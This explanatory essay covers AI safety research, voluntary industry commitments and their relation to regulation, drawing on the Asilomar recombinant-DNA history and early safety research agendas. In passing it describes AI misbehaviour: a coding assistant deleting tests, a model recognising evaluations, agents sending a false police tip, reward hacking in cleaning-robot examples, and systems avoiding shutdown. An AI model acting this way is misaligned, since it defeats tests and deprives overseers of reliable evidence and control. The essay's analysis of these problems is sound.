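# Safety research and voluntary commitments by the AI field, and how they relate to regulation

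## Background: who is calling for what, and where the law stands

AI safety research and voluntary commitments let the people who build AI make it less dangerous without waiting for legislation. Researchers have urged their own field to take such steps for more than a decade. Accounts of this effort usually start with a 2015 open letter calling for more work on making AI systems robust and beneficial.

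In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, called for AI development to slow down (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*). By the end of that month both companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, alongside Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December the companies agreed to the first deadlines, which include hiring an outside auditor by the end of the month (CNA, 2026). No federal statute requires them to do so. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no law on the safety of the most capable AI models, though the European Union and some US states have binding rules on AI. Companies whose own leaders want the technology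 to slow down are therefore largely policing themselves, which raises the questions of how much that can achieve and whether it hastens or delays a law.

### Who "the field" is

"The field" loosely covers university researchers, researchers at companies that sell AI, those companies' executives, non-profit institutes, and professional bodies whose members work in all of these places. Most of these groups are represented among the contributors to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a list of open research problems that came out of a meeting in Singapore in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. The steering committee included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Staff from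 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei contributed, as did staff from the EU's AI Office and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, so researchers drew up the field's agenda alongside some of its regulators.

The field is less united than that list may suggest. In October 2026 three OpenAI researchers said that the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work." OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said the White House accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a great deal of freedom. The day before the researchers' posts, founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week praised the government's hands-off approach, which they expected to raise profits. All of this comes from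 the same Los Angeles Times report.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right about the dismissals, but the two sides' interests clearly differ, since a researcher who finds a problem wants to be free to talk about it and an employer has secrets to protect. Executives have mixed motives too. Some critics read the September calls for a slowdown as an attempt to win over investors before the two companies' public listings. When someone reports that "AI experts" want a particular policy, it therefore helps to know which experts they mean.

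### Terms

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems, whether through accidents, misuse or people losing control of a system. Bengio and colleagues count work as safety research if its purpose is to make AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful." This distinction is blurry in practice. They also observe that doubts about reliability are a main reason businesses hesitate to adopt AI, so making a system more dependable probably makes it easier to sell as well.

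Alignment, one part of this research, means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. If a user asks a coding assistant to get a program through its tests and it deletes the tests, the assistant is capable enough but misaligned. The definition leaves open whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence backed by 29 national governments, allows for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and these can conflict. Alignment alone does not make a system safe, because a model that faithfully helps its user break into a hospital's computers is aligned with the user but unsafe for everyone else.

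Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, where "general-purpose" means able to do many kinds of task. The models that qualify change as AI improves, and people use the term differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends it to leading models in specialised domains, and to the robots and other systems that developers build on frontier models. Lawmakers need a more precise definition. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). This rule is attractive because companies can count operations, but the count measures computation rather than ability. A developer that learns to get more out of each calculation could build a very capable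 model and stay under the threshold.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, with little human involvement. Unlike an agent's mistake, a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. It might measure whether a model can find security holes in software, or whether it misleads its users. Much of what companies promise depends on such tests, since a promise to add safeguards when a model becomes dangerous means little unless somebody can measure the danger. But such tests can be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that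 the model's output frequently referred to the situation as a test. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law requires it to make, though the company may still face pressure to make it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers may decline, Newsday (2026) reported, but a company seeking government contracts might be reluctant to. After Anthropic's unprompted disclosure about the police tip, the White House described notification as "not optional."

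Self-regulation is stronger than a voluntary commitment because an industry or profession both sets its own rules and enforces them. A medical association that can strike off a member is regulating itself. A company that only publishes a promise is not yet doing so, because nobody has said who will check whether it keeps the promise or what happens if it breaks it. President Trump praised the September signatories for "tremendous self-policing," but the White House did not directly answer when the Associated Press asked how it planned to monitor them.

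### What a call may ask for

Calls for AI safety run together three requests that are quite different in practice.

The calls are for three kinds of action. The first is to study a problem. Bengio and colleagues, for example, want researchers to design evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The second is to spend resources. The same group asks for faster public and private investment in safety research, arguing that investment in AI's capabilities keeps outpacing it. The third is to hold back from building something. For example, an Anthropic engineer quit in September 2026 and called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from eluding control.

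Companies give up much more for some safety measures than for others. A company that publishes a better safety test helps its rivals but loses little. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for every sale but share safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry. Spending on safety is a bigger sacrifice, because it takes engineers and computing power away from the next product. Holding back can mean losing the product itself, and a rival may carry on anyway. A company can therefore sign a research agenda in good faith and still refuse to pause, so its signature is poor evidence that it would pause.

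Any of these can also be required by law instead of requested. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The engineer who quit Anthropic was asking developers to stop voluntarily, whereas the bill would require them to.

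### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places legal duties on developers, including identifying and assessing risks. In the United States the binding rules are mostly state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a single national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The count covers all kinds of AI bills, so it doesn't show how many deal with the most capable models. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act of 2024 with a version that relies on notices to consumers, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained that the change removed important testing requirements. No federal statute governs frontier AI safety, and none overrides state AI laws. The main attempts to override them have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency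 statement (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*). *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) presents the executive order as protection for innovators against costly and inconsistent state rules. General law still applies to AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible dangers to consumers.

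This may change. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the bill's two authors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. But President Trump can veto what the new Congress passes. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports little optimism at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was not confident that a comprehensive law would pass within twelve months, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect a signed bill in that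 time. Matt Schruers, who heads the industry association, thought Congress would do something but doubted how comprehensive it would be.

In 2015 no country had a statute on the safety of general-purpose AI, so any action the field took on safety came "before the law." By 2026 that is true only in some places and for some risks. Fiefia would leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states and give catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. States have been legislating on their share. Congress has yet to pass anything on the federal share, which is also where the companies' promises are most needed.

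### Complement and substitute

If a restaurant keeps its own log of refrigerator temperatures, the same log can complement health inspections or substitute for them. It is a complement if the inspector reads it to learn what happened between visits, because the log and the inspection then make each other more useful. It becomes a substitute if the town's restaurants cite their logs as a reason to abolish inspections and the town agrees.

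Voluntary safety work can complement AI law, by making good law more likely or more effective, or substitute for it. An evaluation method could do either, depending on whether a regulator adopts it or a lobbyist cites it as proof that regulators are unnecessary.

Most calls from the field ask for both research and law. The Singapore agenda leaves policy research outside its scope, but in it Bengio and colleagues insist that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability, because developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Preventing those incidents required someone to make developers use the methods they had, rather than more research.

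Regulation also depends on research, because mandatory audits are only worth having if the science exists to support them. Utah's lawmakers are considering whether to require audits of AI companies, and Schruers told the Washington panel that the lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure and against which standard. He represents companies that would be audited, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty, but he is right. Bengio and colleagues, who favour outside scrutiny, also call AI auditing a developing but still immature field.

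## The argument for starting before there is a law

People who want AI researchers to begin safety work without waiting for legislation rarely spell out the whole argument. It has five premises:

1. AI may do serious harm before legislatures act.
2. The people who build AI know things about it that legislators do not.
3. Good rules need tests, and research has to produce those tests first.
4. Early work costs less than later correction.
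5. The field will do the work even though nobody compels it to.

The conclusion that the field should start now depends heavily on the claim that the field will act without being forced to. If that claim is false, the rest of the list mainly supports passing a law quickly.

### The premises and the objections to them

Legislatures often take years to respond to a new danger. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) observe that the world took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI. They took seriously the possibility that AI would outperform people in many critical domains in the 2020s or 2030s. The paper, published in *Science* in 2024, has 25 authors, including Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

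A country without an AI statute still has laws that apply to AI. People can sue a company whose product injures them, and the Federal Trade Commission did not need an AI act to start investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Existing law works well for familiar harms such as fraud. It works less well for failures that nobody has studied, because a court will often ask whether the company could have foreseen and prevented the harm. If no researcher has described a failure or found a precaution against it, the developer can argue that it had no reasonable way to prevent it. Safety research helps courts apply existing law by establishing what a competent developer ought to know. Lawsuits also mostly come after the harm, so they are a poor safeguard against harms as severe as a pandemic.

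Developers know more than legislators about their own models, including what data went into a model, how they tested it and which safeguards failed. But they also have a large financial interest in concluding that the model is safe.

Tax collection deals with the same problem. A shopkeeper fills in her own return because she knows her income better than the tax office does, but the tax office sets the rate and can audit her. AI developers' knowledge of their systems is likewise a good reason to have them supply the evidence of safety, but not to let them judge it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose a similar division of labour. Developers would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits, as companies already do in aviation and for medical devices. Governments would decide what counts as acceptable, have their own experts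 and outside auditors check the argument, and hold developers liable for claims that turned out to be false.

Suppose a government wants to forbid the release of any model that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen. It would need tests to identify those models. According to Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails in one setting may succeed in a slightly different one or after further training. A regulator with poor tests therefore needs a wide safety margin and will end up restricting some harmless models. Better tests would allow a narrower margin, which would benefit companies as well as the public.

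Asking for "more research first" can postpone any rule forever, since there is always more research to do. Whether it does depends on who has to wait for the results. If a model is presumed safe until somebody proves it dangerous, the developer can keep selling it while the tests are bad. If the developer must show that the model is safe, bad tests delay the release, which gives the developer a strong reason to pay for better ones. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want the burden of proof on developers partly for this reason. Some of the rules they propose, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, also need hardly any new science. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved from asking for transparency rules of roughly this kind to asking for mandatory testing.

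A well-known source for the claim that acting early is easier is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not know which changes it will want. By the time the harmful effects are obvious, people have built factories, jobs and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. John McGinnis gives an example in *Accelerating AI* (2010). When engineers first built energy-hungry machines, few people saw any risk in a warmer planet, so nobody knew to ask for a correction while it was still inexpensive.

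Advocates of early action tend to emphasise how expensive late correction is. Collingridge's point that little is known about a technology early on is just as important, and it is the main objection to this premise, because systems that do not exist yet are hard to study. A rough calculation helps show where the two sides disagree. Suppose a research programme costs C and would remove a fraction r of the danger from a disaster that has probability p and would cost D. The programme is worth funding if C is less than p × r × D. With a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, a programme that removed a tenth of the danger would be worth up to $1 billion.

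Those numbers are invented. But when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues say that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too early, they mostly mean that D is enormous compared with C. A sceptic can agree and still argue that r is close to zero, because today's researchers will study the wrong thing.

The record since 2023 suggests that r is small but not zero. The same paper warned that advanced models might behave differently during evaluations. The problem was still unsolved by 2026, when Apollo Research ran into it while examining Claude 4.6.

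Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse, since nobody can foresee which ones will turn out badly. Research easily meets that standard. Giving up a product is harder to justify this way, because it also means losing all the benefits the product would have brought.

The last of the five claims, that the field will act without being compelled to, is the weakest, because competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argue that until researchers make breakthroughs in safety, a developer must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind rivals willing to take more risks. Formal models of such races give similar results.

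McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, had already made a similar case against relying on conscience. He was responding to Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who had suggested that scientists and engineers take a kind of Hippocratic oath not to do research that might lead to AI displacing the human race. McGinnis thought the oath would fail. Many scientists would refuse to take it because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments would not let their own scientists keep it, because computing is too important to defence. Private industry would pay others well to break it. Even scientists who wanted to keep it would struggle, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI in the long run.

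These are strong reasons to doubt the premise when it concerns researchers refusing to build things. The premise is still plausible for safety research, where these reasons are much weaker, because scientists can study safety without losing salary or antagonising a defence ministry.

### Grants, motives and oversight

McGinnis thought scientists would not restrain themselves, but he opposed both government bans and heavy regulation. He argued that countries want AI for military advantage, so any country that gave it up would leave it to worse ones. He also argued that no treaty could be verified, because building a nuclear bomb takes large, conspicuous facilities, whereas "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage."

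He wanted governments to pay for safety instead. The United States would fund research into "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm people. He did not think officials knew enough to write clear requirements for such a system, or even to define the goal well enough to offer a prize for reaching it. He therefore proposed grants like those of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would pick projects that both advanced AI and came with suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow if it worked.

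Much of this still makes sense. Peer review is a reasonable way to allocate funding when nobody knows which approach is right, and it doesn't depend on companies' goodwill. But McGinnis's case against regulation was strongest when anyone might build powerful AI in a garage, and it is weaker now that a handful of companies lead. By 2023 Bengio, Hinton and colleagues were describing frontier models as the product of billion-dollar supercomputers, which regulators can find.

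He also moved too quickly from what is possible to what will happen when he wrote that a substantial possibility of building friendly AI would remove the existential threat. A safe design helps only if developers use it, and a grant to a university does not oblige companies to adopt its findings.

Seth Baum's *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) discusses how to get developers to use safe designs. He distinguishes extrinsic measures, which push researchers through rules or incentives, from intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want safe designs. Most earlier work had focused on extrinsic measures. Baum thinks researchers' own motives matter at least as much, partly because they can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed.

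Baum gives the example of laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs, which generally work although the authorities rarely enforce them. He contrasts these with a constitutional ban on burning the American flag, which some people believe would lead more people to burn flags in protest. An AI rule could backfire in a similar way if researchers saw it as ignorant or hostile and took pride in getting round it. He suggests building social norms within the field, choosing messengers whom researchers respect, and attaching some stigma to harmful work.

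The evidence for this is thin, as Baum more or less acknowledges. Little research existed on how to promote beneficial AI, so he borrowed from fields such as environmental protection. His flag amendment example is a guess about the effects of a law that never passed. His focus on researchers also fits 2017 better than 2026, when executives and investors make many of the important decisions. An employee who cares about safety may still have to choose between going along with a release and resigning.

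Still, the example of the dog owners suggests that a law is easy to enforce when most people already think they ought to do what it requires. If the AI field develops good habits before a statute is passed, the statute will need less enforcement, and in that case voluntary effort complements the law.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want research and government oversight at the same time, because they think each would do badly alone. Without oversight, companies and governments may cut corners to get ahead and leave everyone else with the consequences. If there is no research, making AI safe may remain too difficult, and they write that only extreme governance measures would then stop the corner-cutting. A company that dislikes regulation therefore has a selfish reason to fund safety research, since success would allow milder rules. The researchers asked large companies and public funders to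 put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use.

They propose to deal with uncertainty mainly through a rule that takes effect automatically when AI reaches a stated level of capability. Strict requirements apply at once if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can then agree on the same rule. Those who expect it soon would get strict requirements in time, and those who expect it much later can accept the rule because they think it will restrict little until then. For the most capable future systems, governments should be ready to license development and to halt it.

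Under this plan, companies would publish voluntary "if-then" commitments until regulation is complete, stating the safety measures they will take if they find particular dangerous capabilities in their systems. Outsiders would scrutinise these commitments, and regulators would use the best of them when writing standards for all companies.

An automatic rule takes effect only if somebody detects the capability, a weakness the plan's authors partly recognise when they say that current tests can miss one. Wide safety margins help, but a company setting its own margin before any law exists will be tempted to set a narrow one. The plan also assumes that governments will eventually finish the regulation, and it does not specify what should happen to the interim promises if they never do.

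Even so, it is the most convincing of these proposals. McGinnis explains how to pay for knowledge and Baum explains how to make people want to use it, but neither proposal offers much protection against a company that has the knowledge and ignores it.

### What the biologists did

The NIH, which McGinnis admired for its grants, also attached safety rules to them in 1976. The rules came at the end of an episode that is the closest thing to a test of the argument for starting early.

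In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed inserting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. DNA combined from different organisms is called recombinant DNA. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that people feared new kinds of plague and irreversible changes to the environment.

The biologists themselves raised the alarm. In July 1974, Berg and others published a letter asking colleagues to stop only two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, these were giving bacteria resistance genes of a kind their species did not already have, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The letter asked scientists to think hard before joining other animal DNA to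 plasmids, but did not ask them to stop. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, describe the result as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology.

The moratorium was also meant to be temporary. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could resume. Philippe Kourilsky, who was there, asked how anyone could learn the real danger without experimenting and so taking some risk (*Trust in Science*). Anyone who wants to study AI systems that do not exist yet faces the same problem.

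They decided to estimate the risk, take precautions in proportion to it, and revise the estimate later. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles the participants adopted. Scientists should build containment into the design of an experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. According to *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms*, the participants accepted that their first estimates would be intuitive and expected them to improve as scientists learned more.

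An NIH committee turned these principles into guidelines, which came out in July 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. Physical containment means barriers and laboratory procedures, and biological containment means using organisms that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. Laboratories had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH funding for this research.

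This history supports several of the five premises. The scientists acted before any legislature did, and they wrote rules that allowed for their ignorance instead of using it as a reason to wait. They also held off on experiments they wanted to do, showing more restraint than McGinnis's reasoning about oaths would have predicted. But the effort depended on goodwill alone for only two years, from the letter to the guidelines, and even in that period the participants at Asilomar were not unanimous. After that, scientists also had a financial reason to comply.

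The premise about builders' knowledge is weaker. Biochemists were doing many of the experiments, and *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* notes that they had less experience of managing biological risks than microbiologists did. An AI engineer may likewise understand in detail how a model is trained but know little about how a terrorist would use it.

It is also hard to say how much harm the biologists prevented. Recombinant DNA is now a routine laboratory technique. That may be because the precautions worked, or because the original experiments were never very dangerous. The episode is good evidence that a scientific field can organise a pause and use it to develop working rules, but much weaker evidence that doing so averted a disaster.

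Later critics have objected mainly to who attended Asilomar and what they agreed to discuss. Nearly everyone there was a scientist, and they discussed laboratory safety but left aside who would profit from genetic engineering and whether the public wanted it. Blue and Hogan cite another critic, Ben Hurlbut, who argues that this gets democracy wrong because the public should help decide what a technology is for, not merely hear from experts whether it is safe.

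Berg, however, credited the meeting's success to its narrow focus on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about. A meeting that had also tried to settle the ethics of genetic engineering might well have reached no agreement. Berg also considered it a success that the scientists had avoided stringent government regulation. By that standard, Asilomar partly substituted for a law, even though it led to government guidelines.

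The questions that the scientists had set aside came up again in the 1990s, when companies sold genetically modified food and assurances about containment did not satisfy people worried about commerce and ethics. Many of the original organisers returned to Asilomar in 2000 to ask whether their model would suit newer technologies, and Blue and Hogan report that those attending agreed it no longer would. Opinions had become too polarised for consensus, and too many scientists now had commercial interests. The organisers had reason to be proud of the 1975 meeting, so their doubts are more credible than an outsider's would be.

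### Why the AI field's own meetings changed less

The AI field has gone to Asilomar twice, both times with the biologists' example in mind. In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. AAAI's *Report from the Panel Chairs* lists reflecting on the value of guidelines for research among the panel's tasks. The panel met at Asilomar in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) gives both the symbolism and the appeal of the venue as reasons for meeting there.

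The panellists doubted that computers would soon design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. They also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, and wanted work on defences against AI-driven malware to begin before criminals used it. The interim report contains no guidelines or requests to stop any work.

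Horvitz and Selman explained why their panel differed from the biologists' 1975 meeting. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and were in the middle of a moratorium, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" at a pace its own scientists found somewhat disappointing. The panel led to further study, including the long-running project that Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* traces back to it.

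The panel's confidence is a problem for the argument from expertise. In 2009 a group of leading researchers was reassuring the public about loss of control. Fourteen years later Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others warned that it might happen and be irreversible. Neither group can prove its forecast, but a field whose experts' views shift this far is a poor judge of when it needs to start safety research. That supports beginning cheap research before experts agree on the danger, which is roughly what the panel recommended despite its doubts.

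The second meeting took place in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and scholars from other disciplines to Asilomar. They produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which cover research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Thousands of people have since signed them. One is that people should plan for advanced AI and manage it "with commensurate care and resources". Almost anyone could sign that, because it does not specify how much care is commensurate or who decides. For the same reason, an AI company would probably never find that it had broken the principle. By contrast, the 1974 letter named experiments, so a biologist who carried one out would have known she was breaking the moratorium.

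Blue and Hogan go further and call the principles a harmful diversion that drew attention away from AI's existing harms and served people who stood to profit from AI. Parts of their case are persuasive. The meeting was by invitation, and they point out that prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent. They are less convincing when they say that much of the conference was about circumventing regulation. One session they quote was about how to update legal systems and treaties to keep pace with AI, which sounds more like an interest in having regulation.

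The AI field also wrote its principles before anyone called for a pause, whereas the biologists stopped their work first, then met and wrote rules that let them resume. The Future of Life Institute published its principles in 2017 and called for a pause only in March 2023, when it asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter collected more than 30,000 signatures. No funder was ready to make the pause a condition of funding, and Blue and Hogan rated the chance of a moratorium as slim to none, given the industry's need for profit.

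The AI field can copy some of what the biologists did. Researchers can name particular experiments or capabilities, as the 1974 letter did, and companies have started to write their own scales that match safeguards to risk. Physical containment is harder to copy. A laboratory could keep its bacteria contained because it had no plans to sell them, whereas AI companies build models for millions of people to use. In that respect, AI is more like the genetically modified food of the 1990s than the experiments of 1974.

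The biologists' source of funding is the hardest thing for the AI field to reproduce. Publicly funded scientists led the original Asilomar meeting, before there was much of a biotechnology industry, and their funder could enforce what they had agreed. Frontier AI research takes place largely inside companies that pay for it themselves. Writing about his own field in 2008, in a passage that Blue and Hogan quote, Berg urged scientists at public institutions to work out regulation with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate the research "it will simply be too late".

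As customers, governments have some financial influence over AI companies. But a company with enough private customers can afford to lose a government contract, while a university laboratory that lost its NIH grant in 1976 might have had no other way to pay for the work.

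## What safety research agendas ask researchers to study

Writing a research agenda requires naming a way that AI can fail, explaining why the failure matters and describing a result that would count as progress. Getting a robot across a room without breaking vases it was never told to avoid qualifies as an agenda item, because a researcher can build the room and count the broken vases. The Asilomar principle about managing advanced AI with commensurate care does not qualify, because no experiment could show progress on it.

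Agendas vary most in how clearly they describe what would count as progress. Vague items are easier to agree on, but funders have little idea what they are paying for, and regulators cannot turn such items into rules.

### The 2015 letter and its four questions

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute circulated an open letter at its first conference, in Puerto Rico, and published it about a week later. The signatories, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, wanted more research on making AI robust and beneficial. Max Tegmark hoped to find common ground between people who considered superintelligent AI an existential threat and people who thought the media focused too much on the risks. That is probably why the letter is only four paragraphs long and avoids asking for anything more controversial than research.

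*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the companion paper to the letter, lists the proposed research and reports that more than 8,000 people had signed the letter. Many of the questions are about economics and law, such as which jobs machines will take over first, who should pay when a self-driving car crashes, and whether autonomous weapons can obey humanitarian law. The four questions for computer scientists are about verification, validity, security and control. The paper illustrates validity with a robot vacuum cleaner, which can also illustrate the other three.

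Verification means proving that a system has certain properties or, informally, answering the question "Did I build the system right?" For example, the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner might want to prove that it will never fall downstairs. The proof would have the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", where φ might be that the robot's sensor detects every edge, and ψ that the robot never drives over one. Programmers have verified some ordinary software, including seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying AI is harder because designers know only part of the environment their system will work in, and because a system that learns changes its behaviour.

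Validity is about whether the requirements were the right ones, or "Did I build the right system?" A flawless proof doesn't help if the assumption φ is false, for example because the sensor cannot detect the edge of a glossy black stair, or if ψ is a bad requirement. Russell and colleagues imagine a robot that has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It scores best by dumping the same dirt and vacuuming it up again, forever. Its makers should have asked for a clean floor. A proof could not have revealed the mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

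Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system. For example, a burglar could take over a robot vacuum cleaner through the home's wireless network and drive it around to see inside the home through its camera.

People need control when the other precautions have failed: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The owner of a vacuum cleaner can switch it off, but switching off a more capable system may be difficult, because a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being shut down before the task is finished. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would let people switch them off or change their goals.

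Musk soon gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

Some people doubted that very capable AI would arrive. Russell and colleagues replied that homeowners buy insurance without thinking a fire is likely. The comparison justifies the modest spending they asked for. Their descriptions of progress are uneven, though. A safety proof either works or it doesn't, but for giving a machine human values they could only suggest promising directions, such as having the machine infer what people want from their behavior.

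### Five problems with a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, came much closer to a list of experiments. It covered only accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It left out scenarios about superintelligence because the researchers thought these led to imprecise speculation. It illustrated its five problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices.

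A cleaning robot may knock over a vase because the quickest route to the mess goes through it, which is a negative side effect. Its designers could subtract points for broken vases, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a general penalty for changing the environment, but they showed that one is hard to write. If the robot loses points for any change to the room since it started, it will try to stop other people from moving things too. It is better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is a poor baseline for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Penalising the robot for having too much influence over the room might lead it to destroy the vase so that it no longer has the option of breaking it.

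*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested testing ways to avoid side effects in a simulated room with a simple goal and a different arrangement of obstacles each time. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a similar test, in which an agent has to reach a goal and a box is in its way. The agent earns reward only for reaching the goal, but the researchers also keep a separate score. They subtract 5 from that score if the agent leaves the box against a wall, and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, where nobody can get it out again. The agent has solved the problem if it does well on the separate score without having been told about the box.

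Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a designer who notices that good cleaning usually involves a lot of bleach and so rewards a cleaning robot for using it. The robot could then score well by using bleach whether or not it cleans anything.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns one point for every 100 millilitres of bleach it uses, and cleaning a room takes ten minutes and 100 millilitres. In an hour, the robot can earn 6 points by cleaning 6 rooms, or 600 points by pouring bleach down the drain at a litre a minute. Bleach use was a perfect measure of clean rooms while people did the cleaning, but it stopped being one when the robot started trying to maximise it. This is an example of what economists call Goodhart's law.

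The obvious fixes do not work well. If the designer caps the reward at 6 points an hour, the robot can reach the cap by pouring for 36 seconds. If she instead rewards it for every room where its camera sees no dirt, it can cover the camera. Using the lower of the two scores as the reward works better because the robot then has to cheat on both, but Amodei and colleagues warned that some bad behaviour could still raise every score at once. They also proposed tripwires, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved system would not exploit, but noted that a capable enough system might recognise a tripwire and avoid it. Researchers now face a similar problem with models that can detect when they are being tested.

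Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system whose true objective takes too long to evaluate often. The designers of an office-cleaning robot want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training attempt, so the robot learns from quicker measures such as visible dirt. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments in which the system sees its true reward on only a few attempts. They defined success as learning almost as quickly and reliably as if the system had seen the true reward every time.

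Safe exploration concerns the risks a system takes while it learns. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. The last problem is distributional shift, in which conditions differ from those the system learned in. Behavior the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, and the robot may not detect the difference.

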